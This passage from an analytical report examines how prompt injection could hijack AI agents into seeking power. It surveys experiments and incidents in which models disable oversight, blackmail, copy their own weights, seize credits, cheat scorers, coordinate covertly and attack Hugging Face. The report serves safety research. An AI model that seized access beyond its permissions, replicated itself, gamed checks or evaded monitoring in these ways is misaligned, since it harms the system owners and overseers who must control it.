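An agent has even less reason to gain power when its goal has a natural end. Once it has sent the one invoice the attacker wanted, access to a second mailbox doesn't help it. But the attacker decides whether the goal has an end, and an instruction stored in the agent's long-term memory can keep the agent pursuing it for months.

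A deadline also doesn't help much when the agent can't achieve the goal with the access it already has. If the price list is in a folder the agent can't open, the agent has to get into the folder or fail, however little time is left.

An agent doesn't need to be an optimal planner to find such a means. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a coding agent may decide by itself to download a software library it needs. It adds that models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of schemes to gain money and power. A hijacked model could therefore look for a password because people in its position usually do, without having worked out that power is useful in general.

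### Experiments with a goal in the prompt

Several groups have written a goal into a model's prompt and then given the model a chance to act against its operators. In one Apollo Research test, which Summerfield and colleagues describe, a model was told to make public transport more efficient and that nothing else mattered. It then found information that its developers wanted something different, and it could disable an oversight mechanism to keep pursuing its assigned goal. Models sometimes did so. In an Anthropic experiment, a model blackmailed an employee after finding evidence of an affair in his email.

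Rates vary widely. Summerfield and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board state in 74% of chess games against a much stronger program, while DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after extra training on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate in the control condition was 0.5%. Claude's reason to act came from training rather than a prompt, but the gap between the two conditions shows how much the situation matters.

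*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested models under less pressure than Apollo and Anthropic had. It classes Apollo's test as strongly nudged and Anthropic's as high-stakes, since Anthropic's included a threat to replace the model. Ten models did seven fairly ordinary computer jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget was about to run out. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling a control that would shut the machine down. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the models had to discover it in files and tools.

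The researchers ran eight versions of each job three times per model, for 1,680 runs in total. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The counts in this table can be calculated from the differences between versions that the paper reports.

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
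| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
| Rules vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The shortcut was permitted in 18 of the 86 cases. When the official route was open and the rules clearly forbade the shortcut, models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. Blocking the official route raised the rate to almost 18%, but telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Models also took a permitted shortcut far more often when it was useful. This is decent evidence that models take shortcuts partly because they help, as instrumental convergence predicts, but it covers only short tasks and modest kinds of power.

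In 83 of the 86 cases, the record suggested that the model was using the shortcut to do its job rather than to scheme, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team when its own budget fell short, and wrote that finance would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

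The version with the official route blocked is probably the closest to a hijacking, because an agent's owner won't usually have set up an approved way to do what an attacker wants. But the jobs in these tests came from the user, and a model might break rules more readily for its own user than for a stranger. Reminding the model of the policy may also help, as may giving it an approved way to report that it is stuck. In a follow-up of that version with the two Gemini models on three of the jobs, each change reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

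Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, define power-seeking as a sub-goal that a system adopts to better achieve its assigned objective. They tested 13 models on 400 simulated cases and found large differences between them. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, despite similar capabilities. But a case counted as a failure only if the model completed a risky objective without a monitor noticing, so the failure rates don't measure power-seeking alone. The researchers also found that letting Qwen models reason before answering increased both their capabilities and their misaligned motives.

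### Obedience to a script

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think many of these experiments show less than they appear to. They compare the experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A researcher who reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that test scenarios often prompt AI models in a similar way.

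Critics mainly object that researchers give a model two conflicting goals in a menacing scenario, then treat whichever goal it follows as a sign of its own intentions. The model might only be following instructions. If a prompt recommended one dessert but also said another was better, nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between them. The blackmail experiment ruled out other ways to reach the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so it provides little evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

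The same problem affects tests in which a model is given maths problems to solve and then told to shut down. Models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that a later analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one. This is a good objection to the claim that models have developed a desire for power. For hijacking, however, it matters much less whether the desire is the model's own, because the attacker supplies the instructions. If an agent with access to a company's accounts disables its backups because a planted instruction gave it a reason to, the company is harmed even if the agent was only playing a part.

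The criticism still limits what can be concluded about hijacking from the experiments. The researchers wrote the whole scenario, including the emails and the lack of alternatives, whereas an attacker usually controls one message in an inbox full of genuine ones. The researchers could also give the model its goal directly, while an attacker first has to get the model to adopt it. If a model adopts an injected goal 2% of the time and then breaks a rule for its sake 18% of the time, about one attempt in 280 leads to unsanctioned access. An attacker who orders the agent to seek power avoids the second step, since the agent no longer has to think of seeking power itself.

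### Whether models can hack and copy themselves

Even an obedient agent may not be able to gain much power. The study most directly relevant to copying was published in May 2026 by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research. They prompted each model to break into another machine and install a working copy of a language model there, along with the software that runs it as an agent. Because the prompt assigned the goal of seeking power, the study doesn't measure whether models would try it unasked.

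An agent had to find a weakness in a web application, extract a username and password, log in, move the model's weights across and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, so agents using them installed an open-weights Qwen model instead.

| Model | Refused | Succeeded, excluding refusals | Succeeded, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
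| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 of 124 | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 33% | 16 of 59 |

The paper's headline rates leave out refusals, which makes sense for measuring ability. The last column is more relevant for an attacker who can't choose which runs the model refuses, and GPT-5.4's success rate there is about 15%. The improvement within a year is large by either measure.

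A copy could also make further copies. In one test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the US, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help after the original prompt. Each machine had a different weakness, and the agent forwarded the original prompt each time.

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, had no defences such as intrusion detection, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find a vulnerable server with a suitable graphics processor and enough storage for a model (about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model). Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle today. The study is good evidence that models can carry out the whole sequence,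 but weak evidence about how often they would succeed against real companies.

The UK AI Security Institute has found a similar rise in ability. According to Air and colleagues, its measure of self-replication skill rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and it reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. This is reassuring about models' own tendencies, but an attacker can instruct a model to replicate. An attacker who only wants copies can start an open-weights model on a rented machine, so the main reason to hijack someone else's agent is to gain its permissions.

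### When the goal drifts

Forwarding the exact prompt kept the goal the same in Palisade's chain. A goal can drift when agents restate it in their own words. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, for example, agents kept passing on the "Chain of Minds" after it had lost its original content.

A message like that could gain influence without any agent working out that influence is useful. The theorems about optimal agents aren't needed to explain this. Versions that get agents to repeat them become more common, much as chain letters do, and the others disappear. Copies spread across many agents' files would then meet this report's definition of power-seeking, even though they served nobody.

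The danger seems modest so far, since the messages in those experiments were designed to spread and tended to grow milder. To become more than a nuisance, a goal that changes with retelling would also have to keep some instruction to acquire access, and retelling favours that instruction only if access helps the message spread.

### What might stop the pursuit

An agent that has adopted a goal of gaining power may refuse to carry it out, lose track of it, or do the user's task instead. Air and colleagues found that refusal varied between models, from none of Claude Opus 4's runs to 62% for the larger Qwen model. It also varied between tests of the same model. The Qwen model refused 62% of the time against one target, never in 114 runs against the next, and 78% of the time in the third-stage tests. Presenting the job as an exercise could also get it to comply.

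Those prompts openly asked the model to break into a machine. Refusal gives much less protection when the agent gains power through steps that each look harmless, such as adding a contact, saving a preference or asking a colleague's agent for a file.

A long task can fill an agent's context window before the agent finishes. Air and colleagues therefore split the work of the open-weights models between two agents, but runs that failed after the handover still usually did so because the context window overflowed or the transfer took too long. An agent that runs out of context hasn't necessarily forgotten its goal, but it can no longer help the attacker. An injected instruction would survive this if it were in a file that the agent reloads at every session, or if the agent forwarded it to a fresh copy.

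Palisade's agents had no other job, so the study can't show how much the user's task would have distracted them. Distraction did slow the spread of planted messages among the busy agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. But it is unreliable protection, because an agent can complete both tasks, and an attacker who wants long-term access has good reason to let the user's work continue.

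## How much power many hijacked agents could gain

A single hijacked agent has access to one owner's accounts and, usually, a limited time before somebody notices. An attacker who wanted lasting power would need many hijacked agents, or a few with unusually valuable access.

### A rough estimate

The simplest way to estimate the number is to multiply four factors:

$$\text{agents running} \times \text{share exposed} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{share with broad permissions}$$

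The share exposed is the share of agents that read the attacker's text, and the success rate is the share of those agents that follow its instructions. Broad permissions let an agent do things like run code, make payments or message the owner's contacts.

Suppose 10 million agents are running, 1% of them read the text, 0.5% of those obey it, and 10% of the agents that obey have broad permissions. Then 100,000 agents read the text, 500 obey, and 50 can do something serious. All of these numbers are invented, as are the alternatives in the table, which changes one factor at a time.

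| Factor changed | Low value | Hijacked agents | High value | Hijacked agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 1 million | 5 | 100 million | 500 |
| Share exposed | 0.1% | 5 | 10% | 500 |
| Success rate | 0.05% | 5 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Share with broad permissions | 1% | 5 | 50% | 250 |

If the number of agents stays at 10 million and the other three factors all take their low values, the attacker can expect to get 0.05 agents, which in practice means none. If they all take their high values, the attacker can expect 250,000. This range is so wide that the formula is almost useless as a forecast, but it does show which quantities one would need to know to make one.

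The success rate has been the easiest factor to study, but published figures still range from under 0.5% to over 94%, depending on the model and the attack. Exposure is much harder to estimate. The scans of the public web counted planted text but not the agents that read it. A hidden comment on an obscure page may reach no agents, whereas a malicious update to a popular skill could reach everyone who has installed it. Menlo's survey covers which accounts people share with agents, but not what agents can do in those accounts without asking for approval, which is what matters to an attacker.

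Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the factors may be correlated. An owner who turns off permission checks may also be running a weak model on its default settings. If the 10% of agents with broad permissions obey the text 2% of the time and the rest obey about 0.33% of the time, the average success rate is still 0.5%, but the attacker gets 200 agents with broad permissions instead of 50. The attacker could also get fewer than 50 if companies are most careful with the agents that can do the most.

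### Failing together

In the original example, 10,000 of the agents that read the text have broad permissions. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of obeying it, the attacker would almost always hijack between 30 and 70 of them. At the other extreme, if all 10,000 ran on one model and responded to any given text in the same way, 199 campaigns in 200 would hijack none and the remaining one would hijack them all. The average is 50 in both cases, but only in the first would a typical campaign hijack about that many.

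Real agents fall somewhere in between. Two agents on the same model have different tools, users and text in their context windows, so an injection that hijacks one may fail on the other. But a shared tool or skill can expose agents to the same attack even when their models differ. The tampered release of Amazon Q is about as close to all or nothing as a real case gets. It could have hijacked a large number of agents at once, but a single syntax error protected them all.

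A long period without a successful attack is weak evidence of safety if agents fail together. If attackers run one campaign a month and each has a 1 in 200 chance of success, there is a 74% chance that none succeeds in five years. An attacker who practises on the same model first would have much better odds than 1 in 200.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence on what a large group of agents can do comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own agents began it during a test, so it was not a prompt injection, but it is still relevant to hijacking because it shows how large numbers of agents behave once they are pursuing something unsanctioned.

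*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents stuck with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

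Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own tasks, and when their time ran out, they passed their notes to successors. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability couldn't have reached alone.

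The agents hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them fool an automated scorer. They already had a way to work out every flag, so they had little need to steal answers, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out.

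### How agents joined, and which ones declined

These agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading messages from other agents. Nobody had assigned them to it beforehand. On the morning of 11 July, roughly 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. After one agent showed that a way in worked, over 90% of the 533 agents active in that period took part. Some had received orders from other agents. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it.

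Messages could also get an agent to give up its own task. In one exchange, an agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, then tried to put it off. Another agent wrote that the result would save hundreds of others and asked it to keep its word, and the first agent apparently went ahead. That is a lot of influence for a stranger's message, but the agent had been told, and seems to have accepted, that its own attempt was already worthless. The agents writing and reading the messages also faced the same broken test, so helping each other cheat was useful to both, whereas an attacker who emails an accountant's AI assistant has no such shared interest with it. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which may explain some of their readiness to take orders.

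The agents could not reliably tell who had sent a message. On 13 July, one of them admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, although at least one acted on a signature without checking it. For more than four days before that, an outsider with access to the board could have issued orders in a trusted coordinator's name. In principle, an outsider could hijack a whole group of agents this way if they coordinate through shared text.

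Few agents held back. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but continued to use credentials it shouldn't have had. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher and dropped the idea when the request was vetoed as social engineering. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did.

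The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them, and they found a number of errors in its work. It also classified the motives, and they didn't have time to check that classification closely. They couldn't question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI could redact confidential details, but the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Their remit didn't include how training had produced the behaviour.

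The 90% participation rate shows that agents' behaviour can become nearly uniform within hours when they share a model, a test and a message board, and can see one another's successes. Agents outside the test may have less in common, so the rate doesn't measure how often they would fail together.

### The German wiki

A second group of OpenAI's agents did something similar on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents there, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The edits began in May 2026, and the agents used them to share ways of cheating on tasks and avoiding restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers think this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because its agents had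 permission to use the web. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) adds that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and that OpenAI acknowledged keeping the episode from the public.

Thousands of agent messages were on a public web page where anyone could have added another, though this incident wasn't an injection either.

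### Warning or avoidable failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, regards the Hugging Face incident as a major warning, though she speaks for herself and not for METR. Six months earlier, researchers had documented single agents cheating by editing a test or looking up an answer. Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from that cheating to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She also expects that within six months, leading models will probably be able to keep an unauthorised group of agents running inside such a company without anyone noticing.

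Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, is more critical of this kind of language. In *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, he accepts that the agents did troubling things but argues that talk of agent "civilisations" risks turning an avoidable failure of security and governance into theatre. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, blames OpenAI's sloppiness. He does not think any agent went rogue, because systems built for ExploitGym are supposed to get around restrictions and break into servers.

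Newport wrote before the investigators published, and his explanation accounts for the agents' skill much better than for their organisation. A hacking benchmark doesn't require isolated agents to find each other, divide up the work or sacrifice their own scores. Marcus seems right that better isolation would have prevented the attack. But that is less reassuring about hijacking than about OpenAI's tests, because attackers look for avoidable failures, and a great many agents run on the computers of people who know far less about security than OpenAI does. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, similarly calls the incident a major security failure with real and much more general implications.

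Cotra's forecast is harder to assess. It concerns agents that an AI company has trained and given access to its own computers, and it depends on those agents wanting to stay hidden. The agents at Hugging Face put a lot of effort into deceiving an imaginary scorer and very little into hiding from people.

### Why not run one's own agents?

Criminals can run many agents of their own without hijacking any. In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found about two dozen installations of Cairn, an open-source platform for AI agents, that hackers were using and had accidentally left open to the internet. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, a Reuters report, describes the most prolific of these hackers, a Chinese speaker who gave the agents fewer than 100 characters of instructions and, starting on 25 September, had them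 attack shopping sites in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. About three weeks later, they had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into more than 100. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the whole campaign had used about US$5,000 worth of tokens, or US$50 per successful break-in.

Reuters identified the victims by reviewing the hacker's activity, so the evidence doesn't rest on NorForge alone. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. Deere, which makes farm equipment, had no indication that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the breached site held only product support pages.

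Other attackers have been slightly more involved. Unit 42 describes one who had DeepSeek find targets and start attacks by itself, though the confirmed damage came from exploits he carried out manually. Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices* reports that a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI tools to get into more than 600 firewalls.

So the objection is strong. An attacker's own agent obeys every time, costs very little, and has no other owner who might notice the misuse. Hijacking someone else's agent would be a roundabout way to break into a badly defended website.

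Hijacking agents makes more sense when the attacker wants something that only an insider can reach. After 23 hours of probing, Cairn's agents might have a company's product support pages, whereas a hijacked office assistant starts with an employee's mailbox and files, and coworkers' agents may accept its requests.

Hijacking also makes the victims pay for the models. The saving is minor for a campaign that costs US$5,000, but it would matter for one a thousand times as large, which would cost US$5 million. Hijacked agents with access to payments could also send money directly to the attacker.

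An attacker who hijacks agents is also harder to identify. Fagerland could watch the Cairn hackers because they had left their own platforms exposed. When hackers use their own account with a model provider, the provider can close it. Hijacked agents run on the accounts of many legitimate customers, which the provider can't simply close, and the logs show an employee's assistant doing something slightly unusual.

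The two methods probably work best together. An attacker's own agents can write and test thousands of injections, then use any passwords the hijacked agents leak. Most of the power then ends up with the agents the attacker already controls, with the hijacked agents supplying access.

### What cuts the power short

Agents can lose their access quickly. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on OpenAI's message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Several agents that found their keys no longer worked just waited or reported it to the board. Although the agents could find flaws in other people's systems, they ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when their runs ended.

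Hijacked agents would be harder to shut down. OpenAI was stopping its own experiment, so no customer lost anything. A provider whose customers' agents were hijacked would first have to notice the injection and then work out which agents it had affected. If the agents run on open-weights models, no single company can switch them off.

Defenders also benefit when agents share a model or skill, because one fix can protect every agent that uses it. But the agents may then find another flaw. OpenAI had already discovered in early July that agents were abusing the internal system on which they left messages. It repaired the flaw they had used, replaced the system and wiped the old messages. New agents started work on the evening of 7 July and were exchanging messages again within a day. By 13 July, agents had regained administrator access to the system. Injected text that has already reached the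 agents' memories also stays there after the company closes the route by which it arrived.

Suppose an attacker hijacks 50 agents every week, and owners find and clean up 40% of all hijacked agents each week. The number under the attacker's control levels off at 125, however long the attacker keeps going. If owners clean up only 5% a week, it levels off at 1,000, so slow detection can add more to the total than a clever injection does.

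The estimated number of hijacked agents is a poor measure of an attacker's power, and even 1,000 may not amount to much. Access to 50 strangers' mailboxes is valuable to a thief, but it doesn't add up to control of anything larger. The thief can empty a bank account once before the bank blocks it and the owner changes the password. To gain lasting power, an attacker would have to use existing access to obtain new access faster than the old access disappears, and keep all of it running unnoticed. A single agent with administrator rights at a cloud provider or software supplier could be worth more than all 1,000, because it could give the attacker access to other systems.

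### A threshold for groups

A hijacked group could escape the limit in that example if its agents brought in new agents themselves. At the start, an ordinary worm's reproduction number doesn't depend on how many agents it has infected. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, October 2026) considers what changes if agents help each other. It counts any new active member as growth, whether the group copies a model onto a stolen server or recruits an agent that is already running, so hijacking fits its definition.

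Their equation for a group of $N$ agents is

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu]$$

Here $\tau$ is how long an attempt to add members takes, $p(N)$ is the chance that it succeeds, $\kappa$ is the average number of new members a success adds per existing member, and $\mu$ is the share of members lost during the attempt. The group grows if $p(N) > \mu/\kappa$. If agents worked alone, the chance of success would be the same at any group size, and a large group would shrink or grow at the same rate as a small one.

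When agents pool their work, a bigger group succeeds more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate of a group of tested size $N_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ measures how much collaboration helps. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$ gives the size at which a group begins to grow:

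$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In one illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to grow. $\beta$ is 0.035, so doubling the group reduces its failure rate by only about 2.4%. Even so, groups larger than about 463 agents grow, and smaller ones die out. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the group shrink and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe at any group size.

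The threshold is extremely sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured. If defenders removed agents one and a half times as fast, growth would require a 30% success rate and the threshold would rise from 463 to about 21,000. If $\beta$ were half as large, the threshold would be about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and don't claim that any existing group is near a threshold.

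Several of the model's assumptions favour growth. It assumes that the share of agents lost stays the same however large the group is. If larger groups are easier to notice, losses rise with size and there may be no threshold to cross. At OpenAI, the agents' traffic became so heavy on 4 July that it caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. The model also assumes that new computers, credentials and recruits never run short. The number of agents on OpenAI's message board grew largely because OpenAI kept launching more of them, and activity dropped when a large share of those runs ended. Finally, the model assumes that useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the group's coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". A weaker relationship would only lower $\beta$.

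The central idea is still plausible, because the agents at OpenAI achieved more together than they could have separately. If there is a threshold, occasional large hijackings also matter much more than the average size of a hijacking suggests. Two hundred campaigns that each capture 50 agents might all die out, while a single campaign that captures the same total of 10,000 might keep growing.

Finding out how much power many hijacked agents could gain would require testing large groups of them in controlled conditions. Crawley and Tanaka recommend running these tests on each new generation of models, with gradually larger groups. They note that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on security tasks stop at 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a math problem.

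## What hijacking shows about power-seeking AI that nobody meant to build

Many people doubt that power-seeking AI will arise, since they see no reason for anyone able to build it to do so. Companies and governments want to keep their power, and their leaders would be among the losers if an AI system took it away. They can also test a system before release and shelve it if it looks dangerous.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that such systems are a serious danger, but he gives this objection weight. He points out that if engineers couldn't make planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than keep dying in crashes. Unsafe products are also expensive, and he cites an estimate that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Anyone who created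 a virus that could kill everybody would also have a strong personal reason to keep it in the laboratory.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is that, by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power over people would help those plans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
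4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He put the chance of all this at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

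None of the premises requires anyone to want a power-seeking system. The incentives in the second premise are for systems that can plan and understand the world, because running a company or a scientific experiment takes both. The argument from intention is therefore mostly about whether people would deploy such systems. Carlsmith replies that the dangerous systems will be useful and will behave well in tests. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, who design vaccines in return for food and entertainment but would seize power given the right opportunity. In a pandemic, somebody would put them to work, and anyone who refused would fall behind rivals who used them.

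This reply assumes that training left a flaw in the system that its builders missed or accepted. Someone who expects training to go well, or expects tests to catch any failures, can still feel reassured. Thorstad notes that the leading arguments for the third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, which such a person may also doubt. Hijacking is a problem even if that person is right about training.

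### The step that hijacking attacks

Carlsmith divides the builder's job into making a system that doesn't seek unintended power on some set of inputs, and then keeping the system's inputs within that set. He defines an input as information that arrives through a channel the designers intended. He excludes tampering with the model's weights because, by analogy, a soldier's loyalty needn't survive brain surgery. Text that an attacker plants in an email counts as an input, because the designers meant the agent to read email.

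The builder's intentions guide an agent's training, testing and release, but an injected goal arrives after all three, from someone deliberately looking for an input that makes the agent misbehave. The builder's tests can therefore be a fair guide to how often the agent will misbehave by accident but a poor guide to how it will respond to attacks. Suppose an agent would start collecting passwords after reading one in a billion of the messages it might receive. A test with a million random messages would have about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. If customers' agents read a million messages a day in total, one would trigger it by accident about once every three years. But an attacker who found such a message by experimenting on the same product could send it to every customer the same day.

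The argument from intention assumes that the people who choose an agent's goals are the people who would suffer if it took power. But an attacker who hijacks an agent can also choose its goals, and loses nothing when the company using it loses control of its accounts. In that case the attacker intends the power-seeking, even though nobody who builds, sells or runs the agent does.

Carlsmith might not call this misalignment. In one of his examples, a system trying to make money on the stock market fails because it misjudges a share price, even though its objective is fine. An assistant that mistakes a stranger's text for its user's request seems similar, since it may still be trying to serve the user. But if it then collects invoices for the stranger for a month, it behaves just like an assistant whose objective is to help the stranger. Carlsmith concedes that the line between bad objectives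 and other failures won't always be deep or easy to draw, and suggests that one could drop it and look only at unintended behaviour, which seems sensible here.

However, hijacking is not evidence that training gives models bad goals. It could lead to the outcome in the fourth premise even if the third premise is false. No known hijacking has caused anywhere near $1 trillion of damage, let alone the disempowerment in the fifth premise. According to an expert assessment of AI risks, summarized in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas.

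### What the builder still decides

People who want to keep their power can still decide what an agent is able to do. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who cares about his own income and not his employer's. The employer pays Bob for his work, limits his options by not giving him access to the company bank account, and relies on the law to give him an incentive not to steal.

Limiting a hijacked agent's options works no matter what the agent has read. Incentives are much less reliable. They work on Bob because he has something to lose, but an injected goal may give an agent no reason to care about being caught. The attacker may not care either if the email is hard to trace and there are plenty of other agents to try.

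Carlsmith warns that limits on options depend on Bob's skills, since a better hacker might get into the account anyway. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face. Limits also have to last for the whole task. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes experiments in which agents exceeded their permissions even though their tasks were legitimate and solvable. It concludes that controlling an agent over a long task requires preserving the rules about what it must not do, as well as its goal. A payment limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is therefore much weaker than one the bank enforces.

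Owners can also take permissions back. Carlsmith calls this correction, and thinks its difficulty could vary enormously. A lab that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to remove. Hijacked agents have mostly been easy to correct, because they use accounts and keys that somebody can cancel.

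The argument from intention therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. People who want to keep power have good reason to limit what their agents can do, and those limits hold even when an outsider chooses the goal. But they may not realise how much power they have given an agent, especially when it has access to their mailbox.

### Who ends up with the power

Grey and Segerie separate misuse from misalignment by who or what is mainly responsible, because this suggests where to intervene. They add a third category, systemic risks, in which many actors share responsibility. They also cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which didn't fit a single category. Hijacking is hard to classify because responsibility can shift while the agent is running.

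If the attacker steers the agent throughout, the attacker holds the power, and this is ordinary human misuse of someone else's system. The evidence that attackers can hijack agents is strong, since EchoLeak and agentjacking both worked on real products. The evidence that they can keep control is much weaker, because few recorded attacks used prompts to keep sending an agent new orders.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that people can't carry out plans with many steps through an AI system they can't reliably control. This also applies to attackers who hijack agents. If a hijacked agent follows each of ten orders 80% of the time, it completes the whole sequence only 11% of the time. This unreliability protects a company against a complicated scheme, but not against a simple theft, which may take only one step.

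The attacker could also be arrested, lose their server when the hosting company closes it, or lose interest. An instruction in the agent's memory would keep working, and any passwords the agent then collected or copies it made of itself would serve a goal that nobody was directing. This is plausible but weakly supported, because researchers have demonstrated persistence and self-copying separately, but nobody has shown an abandoned agent gaining access over time.

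The evidence is even weaker for a goal that changes as agents pass it on until it serves nobody. The "Chain of Minds" changed this way in a laboratory, but the agents that repeated it weren't acquiring access to anything.

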